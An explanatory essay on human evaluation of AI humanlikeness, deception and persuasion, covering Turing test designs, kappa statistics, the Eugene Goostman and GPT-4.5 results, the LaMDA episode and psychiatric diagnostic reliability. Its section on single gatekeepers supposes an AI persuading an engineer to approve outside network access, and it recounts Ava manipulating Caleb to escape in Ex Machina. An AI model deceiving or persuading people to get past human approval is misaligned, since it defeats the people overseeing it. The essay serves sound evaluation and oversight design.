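# How many human judges, and which ones, are needed to evaluate AI persuasion, deception and humanlikeness

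## What is measured when people judge an AI?

Human evaluation of an AI system means exposing people to the system and recording what they conclude or how they change. Programmers can score a chess engine by counting its wins, but whether a chatbot seems human, lies without being noticed or changes someone's opinion depends on how people respond to it. Researchers therefore measure those responses, and their results depend on how many people took part, who they were and what they were asked to do.

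In a humanlikeness test, a judge typically exchanges typed messages with one or two hidden parties and then says who is human. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) summarises an experiment by the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen in which participants took OpenAI's model GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of games when it was instructed to play a persona. This figure is the model's pass rate, the share of verdicts in which people take an AI for human.

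A deception test measures whether people can tell when an AI is lying. For example, a chatbot might play the seller of a used car. The researchers have told it that the gearbox is failing, but it assures the buyer that the gearbox is sound. The buyer, or someone who reads the conversation afterwards, then judges whether the chatbot lied.

A persuasion test measures whether a conversation changed somebody's mind. Suppose a woman rates her support for a congestion charge at 40 out of 100, talks for ten minutes with a chatbot arguing for it, and then rates her support at 52. Researchers compare her 12-point change with the change among people who had no such conversation, because opinions shift a little anyway.

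### Verdicts and changes of mind

A judge is a person who gives a verdict or a score on an AI's behaviour, for example by picking out the human in a chat or deciding whether a chatbot selling a car lied about the gearbox. In both cases the verdict can be right or wrong, because the researchers know which party was the machine and what they told the chatbot about the gearbox. They can therefore measure how often a judge errs, in which direction, and whether a second judge would give the same verdict.

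The woman with the congestion charge is a persuadee, a person whose own change of attitude or behaviour is measured. If the next participant talks to the same chatbot and is not persuaded, neither of them has made a mistake, because there is no correct amount to be persuaded. A participant's score may still misstate their opinion if they mark the scale carelessly or the question is badly worded.

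Researchers gain different things from adding judges and from adding people for the AI to persuade. If two judges read the same conversation and disagree about whether the hidden party is human, one of them is wrong, and more opinions may help to show which. If two people respond differently to an attempt to persuade them, neither response is an error, so there is nothing to settle by majority vote. A third person's response gives researchers more information about the average effect and how much it varies.

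People confuse judges with persuadees because one person can be both in the same conversation. The car buyer is a judge when she is asked whether the seller lied, and a persuadee when she is asked how much she would now pay for the car. Similarly, a person who rates how persuasive a text seems is judging the text, and that rating is a different measure from the attitude change the text causes.

### Turing's two designs

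Alan Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) described the game from which most humanlikeness tests descend. An interrogator, meaning a judge who also holds the conversation, questions a hidden man and woman in writing and must say which is which. The man tries to make the interrogator choose wrongly, and the woman tries to help the interrogator. A machine then takes the man's part, and the question becomes whether the interrogator will "decide wrongly as often" as before. Turing called the hidden players "witnesses", a useful word for any human or AI that an interrogator questions in such a test.

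In the machine version, the interrogator knows that exactly one of the two witnesses is a machine, so she only has to compare them and cannot declare both to be machines. The machine must fool interrogators as often as men do, and a single game cannot establish that rate. Turing remarked that one could use a number of interrogators and compile statistics on their correct identifications, but he set the idea aside because he was asking about imaginable computers, not the ones then working. He did not specify how many games would be needed or, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, how long a game should last.

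Turing predicted that in about fifty years computers would play the imitation game so well that an "average interrogator" would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes. Wellyanto and colleagues note that this figure, the best-known in Turing's paper, was a forecast about machines around the year 2000, not part of the criterion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* makes the same distinction and treats the percentage and the time limit as settings that a tester can adjust.

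In 2014 the organisers of a contest at the University of Reading announced that a chatbot named Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test, after it fooled 33% of the judges. Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues (2025) say in *The Imitation Game According To Turing* that the organisers mistook Turing's prediction for a scoring rule. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the trial was also too small to give strong reason to think an average interrogator would do as badly as these judges.

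The proper way to score the imitation game is still disputed, and the choice of rule can decide the result. If a machine fools a third of its interrogators, they are right 67% of the time. The machine therefore passes if the pass mark is Turing's prediction that interrogators would be right no more than 70% of the time. It fails if interrogators must choose the machine over the human more than half the time. Turing's own comparison was with the man–woman game, so applying it requires first measuring how often interrogators are wrong in that game.

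Temtsin and colleagues did run it, with 37 games of each type at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand and no time limit. All but one interrogator correctly identified GPT-4-Turbo, an older OpenAI model, so it failed under all of these rules. GPT-4.5's 73% easily passes the first two marks, and it would also pass the man–woman benchmark unless men can fool interrogators about three times in four. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* describes the Jones and Bergen work as the first to find, within Turing's framework, models that people judged human as often as actual humans. The two experiments do not contradict each other, because they used different models, instructions to the model and time limits, but they make it hard to speak of a single result for the Turing test.

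Turing proposed another arrangement in a BBC radio discussion, *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* (Turing and Braithwaite, 1952). A jury replaces the lone interrogator, and the machine passes if it fools a "considerable proportion" of the jury. Each juror questions a single hidden player, who may be the machine or a human, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. Turing did not say how large a proportion is considerable, and Temtsin and colleagues observe that this leaves the 1952 game without a benchmark.

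Turing worried that jurors with only one witness to question would answer "machine" every time without proper thought. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science interprets their motive as avoiding the embarrassment of being fooled by a machine. Turing proposed that each jury judge many times and that some witnesses be real people, so that jurors who automatically answered "machine" would sometimes be wrong.

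He had reason to worry. At the January 2000 round of the Loebner Prize, an annual chatbot contest, jurors mistook humans for computers ten times and never mistook a computer for a human. In an earlier set of ten interviews involving Parry, a program that imitated a paranoid patient, interviewers made five errors, four of which were taking a human for the machine. These numbers are tiny, but similar suspicion appears in larger tests. Wellyanto and colleagues report that in an earlier experiment by Jones and Bergen, human witnesses passed as human only 66% of the time. GPT-4 with its best instructions passed 49.7% of the time. Jurors may also have the opposite bias and readily see a mind behind any fluent text. Temtsin and colleagues prefer the three-player game partly because it controls for that tendency.

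Turing had noticed even earlier that the outcome would depend on the judge. Proudfoot, in *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test*, quotes Turing's 1948 report on machine intelligence, in which he wrote that whether we regard something as intelligent depends on our own "state of mind and training" no less than on the thing itself. He added that one person might see intelligence in an object where another, who had worked out its rules, saw none. The report then sketches a chess version of the game, in which a "rather poor" player has to guess whether he faces a man or a program. In 1952 Turing likewise wanted jurors who were not experts on machines.

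Proudfoot concludes that for Turing, intelligence lies partly in people's responses to a machine. The philosopher James Moor instead reads the game as a way to gather evidence about what goes on inside the machine. Testers don't need to settle this disagreement, because on either view a judge's verdict on whether a witness was human is right or wrong. But a pass rate counts the mistakes of particular people, so it depends on both the machine and the judges. A published pass rate is therefore incomplete without a description of the judges.

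### Reliability, validity and kappa

Reliability is how closely repeated or independent judgments of the same case agree. Validity is how well judgments measure what they are meant to, which here means how often the witness that judges call human really is human. Judgments can be reliable without being valid, just as a bathroom scale can consistently read three kilos too high.

The obvious measure of reliability is the percentage of cases on which two judges agree, and it flatters them, because people who guess will agree fairly often. Kappa, a statistic that the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced, corrects for this. Suppose two judges each read the same 100 transcripts without conferring, each says "human" for half of them, and their verdicts fall like this:

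| | Judge B says "human" | Judge B says "AI" |
|---|---|---|
| Judge A says "human" | 35 | 15 |
| Judge A says "AI" | 15 | 35 |

They agree on 35 + 35 = 70 transcripts, or 70%. Had each of them tossed a coin, both would have said "human" on 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of transcripts and both "AI" on another 25%, so chance alone would produce 50% agreement. Kappa takes the agreement beyond chance and divides it by the most that was available beyond chance:

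kappa = (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.4

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the level expected by chance, and a negative value means less agreement than chance would give. These two judges agree 70% of the time, but their kappa of 0.4 means that their agreement is only four tenths of the way from chance to perfect.

The correction for chance agreement matters most when jurors say "machine" almost every time, as Turing feared they would. Two people who each say "machine" 90% of the time would agree 82% of the time by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If both always say "machine", they agree completely, but chance agreement is also 100%, so the formula becomes zero divided by zero. Their agreement doesn't show whether they can tell one witness from another.

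Judges can have a high kappa and still be wrong. In the table, the judges disagree on 30 transcripts, and exactly one of them is correct each time. On the 70 where they agree, both are correct or both are wrong. If they are right on all 70, they have given 170 correct verdicts out of 200, an average accuracy of 85%. If some shared habit has misled them on all 70, the average is 15%. Disagreement therefore limits how accurate the judges can be on average, but agreement guarantees little accuracy. For example, two judges who believe that spelling mistakes prove a writer is human will agree that a chatbot that makes spelling mistakes is human, and both will be wrong.

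In a persuasion test, each person's change of opinion is a separate result, so low agreement between two people is not evidence against either result. Reliability depends on whether the questionnaire would get the same answer again from a person whose opinion has not changed.

### Three meanings of "panel"

Researchers use "panel" for arrangements that support different conclusions. Strictly, a panel is several people judging the same case, and it matters whether they talk to one another before answering.

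Independent judges each record a verdict before hearing anyone else's. Researchers can then measure their agreement with kappa, see which cases divide them, and, if needed, combine the verdicts into one by a vote or an average. A deliberating group discusses the case and returns one agreed verdict. Discussion may bring out a clue that only one member noticed, but it may also let a confident member sway the others. Unless the members wrote down their opinions beforehand, researchers can't tell which happened.

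Wellyanto and colleagues had people play a game in which an impostor imitates a particular person the interrogator knows, then interviewed the players about the clues they had used. Four researchers sorted the answers into categories, discussing disagreements until they reached consensus. Because they deliberated and never coded the answers independently, there is no agreement statistic, and they describe this part of their work as exploratory.

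A sample drawn from a population is different from a panel of judges, though survey companies also call it a panel. Its members need not judge the same case, and they may not be judges at all. For example, a few hundred persuadees form a sample, and their average shift estimates how the wider population would respond. Interrogators usually form a sample too, because each holds a separate conversation. When Wellyanto and colleagues built an AI system to impersonate one member of their team, his friends and colleagues served as interrogators. They chose the system over a human impostor in 7 of 10 rounds, and the real man over the system in 13 of 20. Neither result is distinguishable from chance, since coin tosses would produce a split at least as lopsided as the first about a third of the time, and as the second about a quarter of the time. Kappa can't be calculated from these rounds, because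 each was a new conversation with a single verdict.

Turing's jury falls somewhere between these arrangements. His phrase "considerable proportion" makes sense only if jurors can return different verdicts, but he did not say whether they could confer first. If each juror questions the witness separately, twelve jurors produce twelve conversations, and the machine may do better in some than in others. Any disagreement may then come from differences between the jurors or from what the witness said to each of them. To separate these causes, researchers have to show the same conversation to several displaced judges, people who read or hear an exchange that someone else conducted. Researchers can then measure agreement, but displaced judges cannot ask questions of their own, as an interrogator can.

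## What can one judge's verdict show?

One person's verdict can prove that something is possible. If a chatbot convinces one careful judge that it is human, that disproves the claim that no chatbot can, however many other judges it fails to convince. But one verdict barely helps to estimate how often the chatbot would convince people.

One judge's mistake can prove that an AI is able to fool someone only if the judge would probably not have made the mistake anyway. In Turing's three-player game, an interrogator who guesses at random mistakes the machine for the human half the time, so one wrong choice may have nothing to do with what the machine said. Similarly, a persuasion test with one participant has no comparison group to show whether she would have changed her mind anyway.

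Researchers also cannot rely on what judges say about their own performance. The journalist Dan Falk was judge J-18 at a 2012 contest at Bletchley Park, and wrote in *What It's Like to Judge the Turing Test* that in several cases "the computers gave themselves away nearly from the start". *Fundamental Artificial Intelligence*, by Shah, Warwick and colleagues, includes a conversation from the same contest in which J-18 took a chatbot for a person. The program had produced a line from a Monty Python sketch about a five-minute argument, and the judge replied that it sounded "suspiciously human". Falk's article mentions no such mistake. *Passing the Turing Test Does Not Mean the End of Humanity* (Warwick and Shah, 2015) describes an Oxford philosopher and his students who got five of nine games right at a 2008 contest but wrote that they had easily told humans from machines.

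### When the machine fools nobody

Suppose a machine would fool a share p of the population from which the judges come. A judge picked at random then has a chance of 1 − p of seeing through it, and n independent judges all see through it with probability (1 − p)^n. To find the highest value of p that is still reasonably compatible with a machine fooling nobody, set that probability to 5% and solve for p:

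(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is the 95% upper bound on the true rate. If the true rate were any higher, the chance of the machine fooling none of the n judges would be below 5%.

When a machine fails to fool its only judge, the upper bound on its true rate of fooling people is 95%. A chatbot that one colleague sees through could therefore still fool nine people in ten. If no judge is fooled, the bound falls to 26% with ten judges, 9.5% with thirty and 3% with a hundred. About 300 judges are needed to bring it below 1%. If the machine fools its only judge, the same reasoning excludes only true rates below 5%.

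The formula assumes that testers choose judges at random and would report the result whatever the verdict. Famous single cases usually violate the second assumption, because people hear about them only when the verdict is surprising.

### Lemoine and LaMDA

In June 2022 the Washington Post reported that Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, believed the company's conversational language model LaMDA was sentient. He told the Post that if he hadn't known it was a program, he would have taken it for a "7-year-old, 9-year-old kid that happens to know physics", according to Fortune's *Google employee reportedly put on leave after claiming chatbot became sentient* (2022).

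Lemoine (2022) had made his case to colleagues in *Is LaMDA Sentient?*, an interview that he and a collaborator conducted with LaMDA that March. Early on, he told LaMDA he assumed it would like more people at Google to know that it was sentient, and asked if that was true. LaMDA's reply was an emphatic yes. He later told it that the purpose of the conversation was "to convince more engineers that you are a person". Lemoine did ask whether he might be projecting, and he remarked that LaMDA often described things it could not have done, such as being in a classroom. In the published version, he explained that he and his collaborator had joined several chat sessions into one and edited some of their own prompts, but none of LaMDA's replies.

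A language model may well agree with a leading question whether or not it is sentient, so these answers are weak evidence. An obvious control would have been to ask LaMDA, just as warmly, whether it wanted people to know that it was *not* sentient. If it had agreed to that too, its original answer would have been no evidence of sentience.

Lemoine's verdict also differs from a verdict in a Turing test because he knew that LaMDA was a machine, and there was no known correct answer against which to check his claim that it was sentient. In a post quoted in Friendly Letter's *Has an AI program gone sentient and what does that mean*, he wrote that sentience had no accepted scientific definition, so everyone was relying on personal, spiritual or religious beliefs. Kahn (2022) reported in *A.I. experts say the Google researcher’s claim that his chatbot became ‘sentient’* that AI researchers almost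 unanimously thought he was wrong. One of them, Margaret Mitchell, argued that such systems only mimic how people speak, according to Michigan Public (2022). Her argument is a reason to distrust the transcript as evidence, regardless of how many of her colleagues agreed with Lemoine.

The case shows that someone who worked on AI and knew he was dealing with software could, after long conversations with a 2022 language model, become convinced that it had feelings and act on that belief. According to *LaMDA Comes Alive?*, Lemoine hired a lawyer to defend LaMDA's right to exist and spoke to a member of the House Judiciary Committee. Google put him on leave for breaking confidentiality. Nobody measured his beliefs beforehand, so we don't know how much of his conviction came from the conversations and how much from what he already believed.

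Estimating how often LaMDA had this effect requires knowing how many people talked to it and what each concluded. According to ABC7 News' *No, Google's AI is not sentient*, Google said that hundreds of researchers and engineers had talked to LaMDA and that the company was "not aware of anyone else" making such claims. Popular Science's *Unpacking Google’s ‘sentient’ AI controversy* quotes a stronger version from the New York Times, that hundreds "reached a different conclusion". Employees who privately wondered whether LaMDA was sentient would fit Google's wording but not the newspaper's.

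Suppose Google had asked 300 of its technical staff and only Lemoine had said yes. The 95% interval, meaning the range of true rates reasonably compatible with that result, would reach nearly 2% for those staff. The public's rate could be higher or lower. Mitchell predicted, "If one person perceives consciousness today, then more will tomorrow." Even a rate of 0.1% would mean 100,000 people among 100 million users, so Lemoine's case may be very unusual and still be a fair warning.

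Alex Garland's film *Ex Machina* is a useful thought experiment that takes the single-judge design further. Caleb, a programmer, spends a week at his employer's house interviewing Ava, who is visibly a robot, to decide whether she is conscious. His employer, Nathan, has chosen him and designed Ava to appeal to him. Caleb falls for her and helps her escape, and Nathan reveals that the real test was whether she could persuade him to do so, which means Caleb was being tested when he thought he was the judge. His behaviour proves that Ava could persuade him within a week. It can't show how many other people she would have persuaded, or whether her conversation, her face or Caleb's loneliness made the difference, since Nathan varied none of them. A failure might have taught Nathan more, because a machine that couldn't persuade the man it was designed for would probably have done no better with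 other people.

### Eugene Goostman's thirty judges

The 2014 contest that made the chatbot Eugene Goostman famous had thirty judges. In each game, a judge spent five minutes typing to a human and a chatbot side by side. Each judge played five games, one against each competing chatbot. The University of Reading's *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014) reports 300 conversations in total, but each judge met Eugene only once, so the claim that it passed rests on thirty verdicts, ten of which went in its favour.

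Ten out of thirty is 33%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 19% to 51% (using Wilson's formula for proportions). The same result could have come from a chatbot that fools one person in five or from one that fools nearly half. The organisers' pass mark was "more than 30%", so the chatbot would have failed if it had fooled nine judges instead of ten. A chatbot with a true rate of 25% would still fool ten or more judges out of thirty about one time in five, and having five chatbots in the contest raised the chance that at least one would pass by luck.

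*Eugene Goostman has done it again!* (Shah, 2014) lists Eugene's earlier scores as 25% in 2008 and 29.17% in 2012. *Can machines think?* (Warwick and Shah, 2015) describes a steady improvement in the best machine's performance over the three contests. The improvement may have been real, but both earlier scores lie well inside the 2014 interval, so chance could account for all of it.

The 33% also depends on what counts as fooling a judge. Judges could mark each hidden party as human, machine or unsure, and the organisers counted "unsure" as a point for the chatbot. The ten transcripts that Warwick and Shah printed show that six judges marked Eugene as human and four were unsure. The university's announcement that Eugene had convinced 33% of the judges that it was human was therefore wrong by the organisers' own records. Other scoring rules give very different results from the same thirty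 games:

| What counts as a point for Eugene | Judges | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eugene marked human and the real person marked machine | 2 | 7% | 2% to 21% |
| Eugene marked human | 6 | 20% | 10% to 37% |
| Eugene marked human or unsure (the organisers' rule) | 10 | 33% | 19% to 51% |
| Any error or doubt about either party | 13 | 43% | 27% to 61% |

Warwick and Shah rejected the 43% figure as too generous to the machine, but their own rule counts an "unsure" verdict as a point for the machine. During the contest, a technical fault left another chatbot, Cleverbot, silent for one whole game. The judge marked it "unsure", which is a point for Cleverbot under this rule. Warwick and Shah accept that a machine could in theory pass the test by saying nothing.

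Judge 16 marked Eugene as a machine but then gave it 100 out of 100 for humanlike conversation. In a sample of thirty, one judge's marking error changes the result by more than three percentage points.

Critics disputed the pass mainly on other grounds. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *My Conversation with “Eugene Goostman,” the Chatbot that’s All Over the News*, objected that 30% was only Turing's forecast. According to Imperial College London's *DoC Professor disputes whether computer 'Eugene Goostman' passed Turing Test*, Murray Shanahan, a professor of computing, made the same objection. He added that five minutes was too short and that posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian bent the rules by excusing poor answers. The inventor Ray Kurzweil had bet Mitch Kapor that a computer would pass by 2029, with $20,000 going to the winner's charity. People around the world congratulated him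 on winning, but he replied that the claim of a pass was premature.

Warwick and Shah answered that testers should use the figures in Turing's prediction, because he gave none for the game anywhere else. They also argued that hundreds of judges are unnecessary, because Turing spoke of a jury, which they took to mean about twelve people. But twelve judges are too few to measure precisely how often a machine fools people. If it fooled four of them, the 95% interval would run from 14% to 61%.

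### A thousand games

The experiment behind GPT-4.5's 73% pass rate was much larger. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, recruited 284 participants, 126 of them undergraduates and 158 paid volunteers from the online platform Prolific. They posted a preprint in 2025, and the journal PNAS published the paper with a further experiment in May 2026.

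Each participant played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as human witness. The interrogator exchanged messages with a human and an AI on a split screen for up to five minutes, then had to choose which was human. Interrogators could report how confident they were, but they could not answer "unsure". Eugene's 33% and GPT-4.5's 73% therefore measure different things. The closest match to the newer rule is the top row of the table above, where two of thirty judges clearly preferred Eugene to the real person.

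After exclusions, Jones and Bergen had 1,023 games. GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B played some of them with instructions to act as an introverted young person who uses slang. These are the overall results, with Wilson intervals calculated from the published counts:

| AI witness | Games | Pass rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 254 | 73% | 67% to 78% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 247 | 56% | 50% to 62% |
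| ELIZA | 133 | 23% | 17% to 31% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 125 | 21% | 15% to 30% |

Without the persona, judges chose GPT-4.5 over the real person only 36% of the time and LLaMa only 38%, so passing the test depended on the instructions as well as the model. The undergraduates were somewhat harder to fool than the online participants, but both groups chose GPT-4.5 with the persona over the real person most of the time.

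Jones and Bergen counted a model as passing if interrogators did no better than chance at picking out the human. A weak experiment makes this standard easier to meet. With only ten games, interrogators could spot the machine seven times and still not beat chance by the usual statistical test. Interrogators who clicked at random would also give every machine a pass rate of about 50%.

The study included ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, to check that interrogators could detect a machine at all. If they had been unable to tell even ELIZA from a person, their failure to detect LLaMa would not have been evidence that it seemed human. They judged ELIZA to be the human in only 23% of games, far below the 50% expected from guessing, so as a group they were paying attention and the format gave them enough information to detect it.

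Still, 23% is high for such a crude program. If every interrogator had either recognised ELIZA or guessed, nearly half would have had to guess to produce that figure. But Jones and Bergen found that in many of the conversations, interrogators had reasoned badly rather than guessed. They took ELIZA for a human because it seemed sarcastic or rude, which they did not expect of an AI.

The check matters more for LLaMa than for GPT-4.5. Guessing pulls a pass rate towards 50% from either side, so it could help to explain LLaMa's 56%, but it can't produce GPT-4.5's 73%. Most interrogators who chose GPT-4.5 must have taken something in its messages as a sign of a human. The ELIZA result also shows only that interrogators could detect a large difference. GPT-4o's 21% shows that they could also pick out a modern language model when it had no persona to play.

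Jones and Bergen added an experiment for PNAS to test whether five minutes had been too short. They recruited 205 new online participants for 396 fifteen-minute games. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so the researchers used GPT-5 with the same persona. GPT-5 had a pass rate of 59%, against 56% for LLaMa and 17% for ELIZA. Both modern models passed again, although GPT-5's lead over the human witnesses was only just statistically significant.

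The extra time may have helped interrogators a little. Among online participants alone, LLaMa's pass rate was 65% in the five-minute games and 56% in the longer ones, a drop small enough to be due to chance. We can't tell from GPT-5's lower score whether the extra time helped, because the model and the time limit changed together.

### When one person holds the key

Each interrogator in the five-minute games met GPT-4.5 with the persona only once. A 73% pass rate would result if everybody had a 73% chance of choosing it as the human, or if 73% of people always chose it and the rest never did. One verdict per person isn't enough to tell which is true, but the difference hardly matters for predicting how a large population will respond.

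Whether a few people always give in or everyone occasionally does matters a great deal when one person can approve an action alone. Suppose that an AI system may connect to outside networks only if the engineer on duty approves. The company tests the system on 100 employees, and it persuades two of them, an average of 2%. If those two would give in every time and the other 98 never would, the system will succeed whenever one of the two is on duty and fail on every other night. If everyone instead has the same 2% chance of giving in, no night is riskier than another, but over 100 independent attempts the system has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once.

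Shah and colleagues acknowledged that some people are easier to deceive than others, and recruited as many and as varied judges as they could to balance this out. That is sensible for estimating an average, but a company worried about its gatekeeper needs to know about the individual differences that averaging removes.

It could test the gatekeeper herself repeatedly. If she refused all thirty times, the earlier formula would put her chance of giving in below 9.5%. But the formula assumes that the attempts are independent, and she would remember the previous ones and probably guess that she was being tested, so the true bound is looser.

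The company can also require more than one person's approval. If two engineers must both approve, and each independently has a 2% chance of giving in, the chance that both give in is 0.04%. Caleb could open the doors without anyone else's consent. Lemoine's conviction did not determine what Google did with LaMDA, because a vice president and the head of responsible innovation examined his evidence and rejected it, as Fortune reported.

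## How far do two judges agree about the same case?

Psychiatrists began measuring agreement between judges decades before anyone ran large tests on chatbots. Most mental disorders have no blood test, so a diagnosis depends on what the psychiatrist asks and how she interprets the patient's answers. An interrogator in a Turing test works in much the same way, but researchers can check her verdict because they know which witness was human. Psychiatrists have no answer key for a diagnosis such as schizophrenia, so they often measure reliability (whether judges agree) instead of validity (whether judges are right).

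In *Reliability of Psychiatric Diagnoses* (Beck, Ward and colleagues, 1962), pairs of psychiatrists examined 153 patients independently. They gave the same specific diagnosis 54% of the time, and 81% of the time when both felt certain, so their confidence was worth recording. When they rated the depth of a patient's depression on a four-point scale, they came within one point of each other 99% of the time, though two people picking points at random would do so 62.5% of the time.

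### Why psychiatrists disagree

Suppose two psychiatrists see the same man on the same day. He may mention his drinking to one and not to the other. Only one of them may ask whether he hears voices. Both may learn that he sleeps four hours a night, but one may take this as a sign of depression and the other as a sign of mania. Or they may agree about every symptom and still choose different diagnoses, because their manual doesn't say which symptoms each diagnosis requires.

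In 1962, Ward and colleagues tried to measure how much each kind of problem contributes to disagreement between psychiatrists. *The Reliability of Psychiatric Diagnosis Revisited* (Aboraya, Rankin and colleagues, 2006) reports that one experienced psychiatrist interviewed a patient, another interviewed the same patient a few minutes later, and the two then met to work out why they had disagreed. They attributed 62.5% of disagreements to inadequate diagnostic categories, 32.5% to inconsistency among the psychiatrists and 5% to changes in the patient.

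These percentages are less precise than their decimals suggest. The psychiatrists were explaining their own disagreements, and it is more comfortable to blame a manual than a colleague. A patient is also unlikely to change much in a few minutes. Still, the manual was partly at fault. Early editions of the American Psychiatric Association's *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM) described disorders too briefly to give psychiatrists much to apply. The third edition, DSM-III, introduced detailed criteria for each diagnosis in 1980.

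A later experiment, reported in *Sources of unreliability in depression ratings* (2009), separated the causes of disagreement better because independent assessors classified them. Two raters independently interviewed each of 30 patients with depression on the same day. The assessors then studied the videotapes, the transcripts and the raters' reasons for their scores. They attributed 39% of the discrepancies to raters interpreting the same information differently, 30% to raters obtaining different information because they asked different questions, 27% to different scoring rules, and 4% to lapses in noticing or remembering.

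In one experiment, experienced raters who had trained together to score consistently had a reliability of 0.93, where 1 is perfect. Experienced raters without that training had a reliability of only 0.55, below the 0.77 of people who had never used the rating scale, so practice alone did not make these raters agree. Each group conducted only a third of the interviews, and the exact ranking could easily change in a larger experiment.

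When interviewers follow a fixed script, patients can be the main source of disagreement. *Psychometric Properties of the Diagnostic Interview for Sexual Dysfunctions in Women* reports repeated structured interviews with the same participants. Differences in what the participants reported explained 73% of the mismatched diagnoses under DSM-5, the fifth edition of the manual, and 92% under the World Health Organization's ICD-11. So Ward's 5% is not a general estimate of how much patients contribute to disagreement, which depends on how freely the clinicians ask questions and how much time passes between interviews.

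Two judges may also agree because they share a habit that other judges lack. In the 1960s, hospitals in New York diagnosed schizophrenia far more often than hospitals in London, and manic-depressive illness less often. *The Evolution of the Classification of Psychiatric Disorders* (Surís, Holliday and North, 2016) describes the US–UK study that investigated this difference through interviews, videotapes and case records. The study found that the psychiatrists differed more than the patients did. London psychiatrists would have diagnosed many of the New York patients diagnosed with schizophrenia as having manic-depressive illness instead.

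Kendell and colleagues (1971), in *Diagnostic Criteria of American and British Psychiatrists*, showed videotaped interviews with three American and five English patients to large audiences of psychiatrists in both countries. Everyone saw the same interviews, so differences in the patients or the interviewing could not explain the major disagreements in diagnosis. The American definition of schizophrenia included patients whom British psychiatrists would have called depressed, manic or neurotic. A study that compared only New York psychiatrists with one another could have found good agreement and missed the difference between countries.

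### A recording or a second interview

Researchers who want a second opinion on a patient can play a recording of the first interview to another clinician. Alternatively, they can have the other clinician hold a separate interview without knowing what the first one concluded. A recording removes two of the possible causes of disagreement:

| Cause of disagreement | Possible with a shared recording? | Possible with separate interviews? |
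|---|---|---|
| The patient answers differently | No | Yes |
| The clinicians ask different questions | No | Yes |
| The clinicians interpret the same answers differently | Yes | Yes |
| The diagnostic categories are vague | Yes | Yes |

*Method Matters* (Chmielewski and colleagues, 2015) compared the two methods directly. The mean kappa was 0.80 when the second clinician used a recording and 0.47 when they held a separate interview. Disagreement as a share of the amount expected by chance is 1 minus kappa, so it was 20% with a recording and 53% with separate interviews.

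A recorded interview can also sway the second clinician toward the first one's opinion. If the first clinician decides early that a patient isn't manic and stops asking about mania, a colleague who listens to the tape has little evidence for a different view. Their opinions then aren't independent, because the first clinician largely determined both.

The right method depends on the question. A hospital can learn a lot from a shared recording about whether its staff apply the manual consistently, but finding out whether another clinic would have given a patient the same diagnosis requires separate interviews.

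Judges who see identical evidence can still disagree often. In *Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century* (Boberg, Henriksen and colleagues, 2026), 1,038 doctors in 19 countries diagnosed patients from written descriptions. Each doctor received two of nine cases and chose from a list of 30 disorders. Two doctors who read the same case agreed about 55% of the time, against 13% expected by chance. That gave a reliability of 0.48 on Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that allows for many judges who each see only some of the cases. Neither seniority nor years of experience made a significant difference.

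The doctors' agreement varied widely from case to case. For one patient, 94% of them chose bipolar disorder. For another, whose case the researchers had written to fit the criteria for schizophrenia, 41% chose obsessive–compulsive disorder and 37% chose schizophrenia. Boberg and colleagues included several schizophrenia cases because earlier research had found them difficult. The same doctors would have had a higher alpha on an easier set of patients.

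### The dispute over DSM-5

The difficulty of the cases was also central to an argument about the field trials of DSM-5. Regier, Narrow and colleagues (2013), in *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II*, randomly assigned patients at eleven academic centres to two clinicians. The clinicians interviewed each patient on separate occasions, in their usual way and without knowing of any earlier diagnosis. These are some of the results for adults:

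| Diagnosis | Overall kappa | Lowest and highest site |
|---|---|---|
| Major neurocognitive disorder (broadly, dementia) | 0.78 | 0.75 and 0.80 |
| Post-traumatic stress disorder | 0.67 | 0.63 and 0.69 |
| Bipolar I disorder | 0.56 | 0.27 and 0.73 |
| Borderline personality disorder | 0.54 | 0.34 and 0.75 |
| Major depression | 0.28 | 0.13 and 0.42 |

The kappa for major depression, one of the most familiar diagnoses in psychiatry, was only 0.28, and it was the same in the trials with children and adolescents. There were also large differences between clinics that the overall figures don't show. Clinicians at one site agreed well about bipolar disorder, but those at another agreed about it no better than clinicians elsewhere did about depression.

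Regier and colleagues called kappas from 0.40 to 0.59 "good" and those from 0.60 to 0.79 "very good". *Standards for DSM-5 Reliability*, a letter from researchers who had run the DSM-III field trial, objected that these researchers had required a kappa above 0.7 for good agreement. Of the 23 diagnoses that the DSM-5 trials measured precisely enough to report, only major neurocognitive disorder would have met that standard. The letter quotes an earlier commentary by the statistician Helena Kraemer and colleagues, who thought a kappa above 0.8 for a DSM-5 diagnosis would be "almost miraculous".

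The critics' objection was reasonable, because relabelling a number does not make clinicians more consistent. But Kraemer, who advised the DSM-5 task force, also argued that how researchers measure agreement can dramatically change kappa, according to Psychiatric News' *DSM Developers Employ Strategies to Strengthen Diagnostic Reliability*. The DSM-IV trials had used carefully selected patients, highly trained clinicians and structured interviews, and the second clinician often watched a videotape. The DSM-5 researchers accepted patients with several disorders or unclear symptoms, as an ordinary clinic would.

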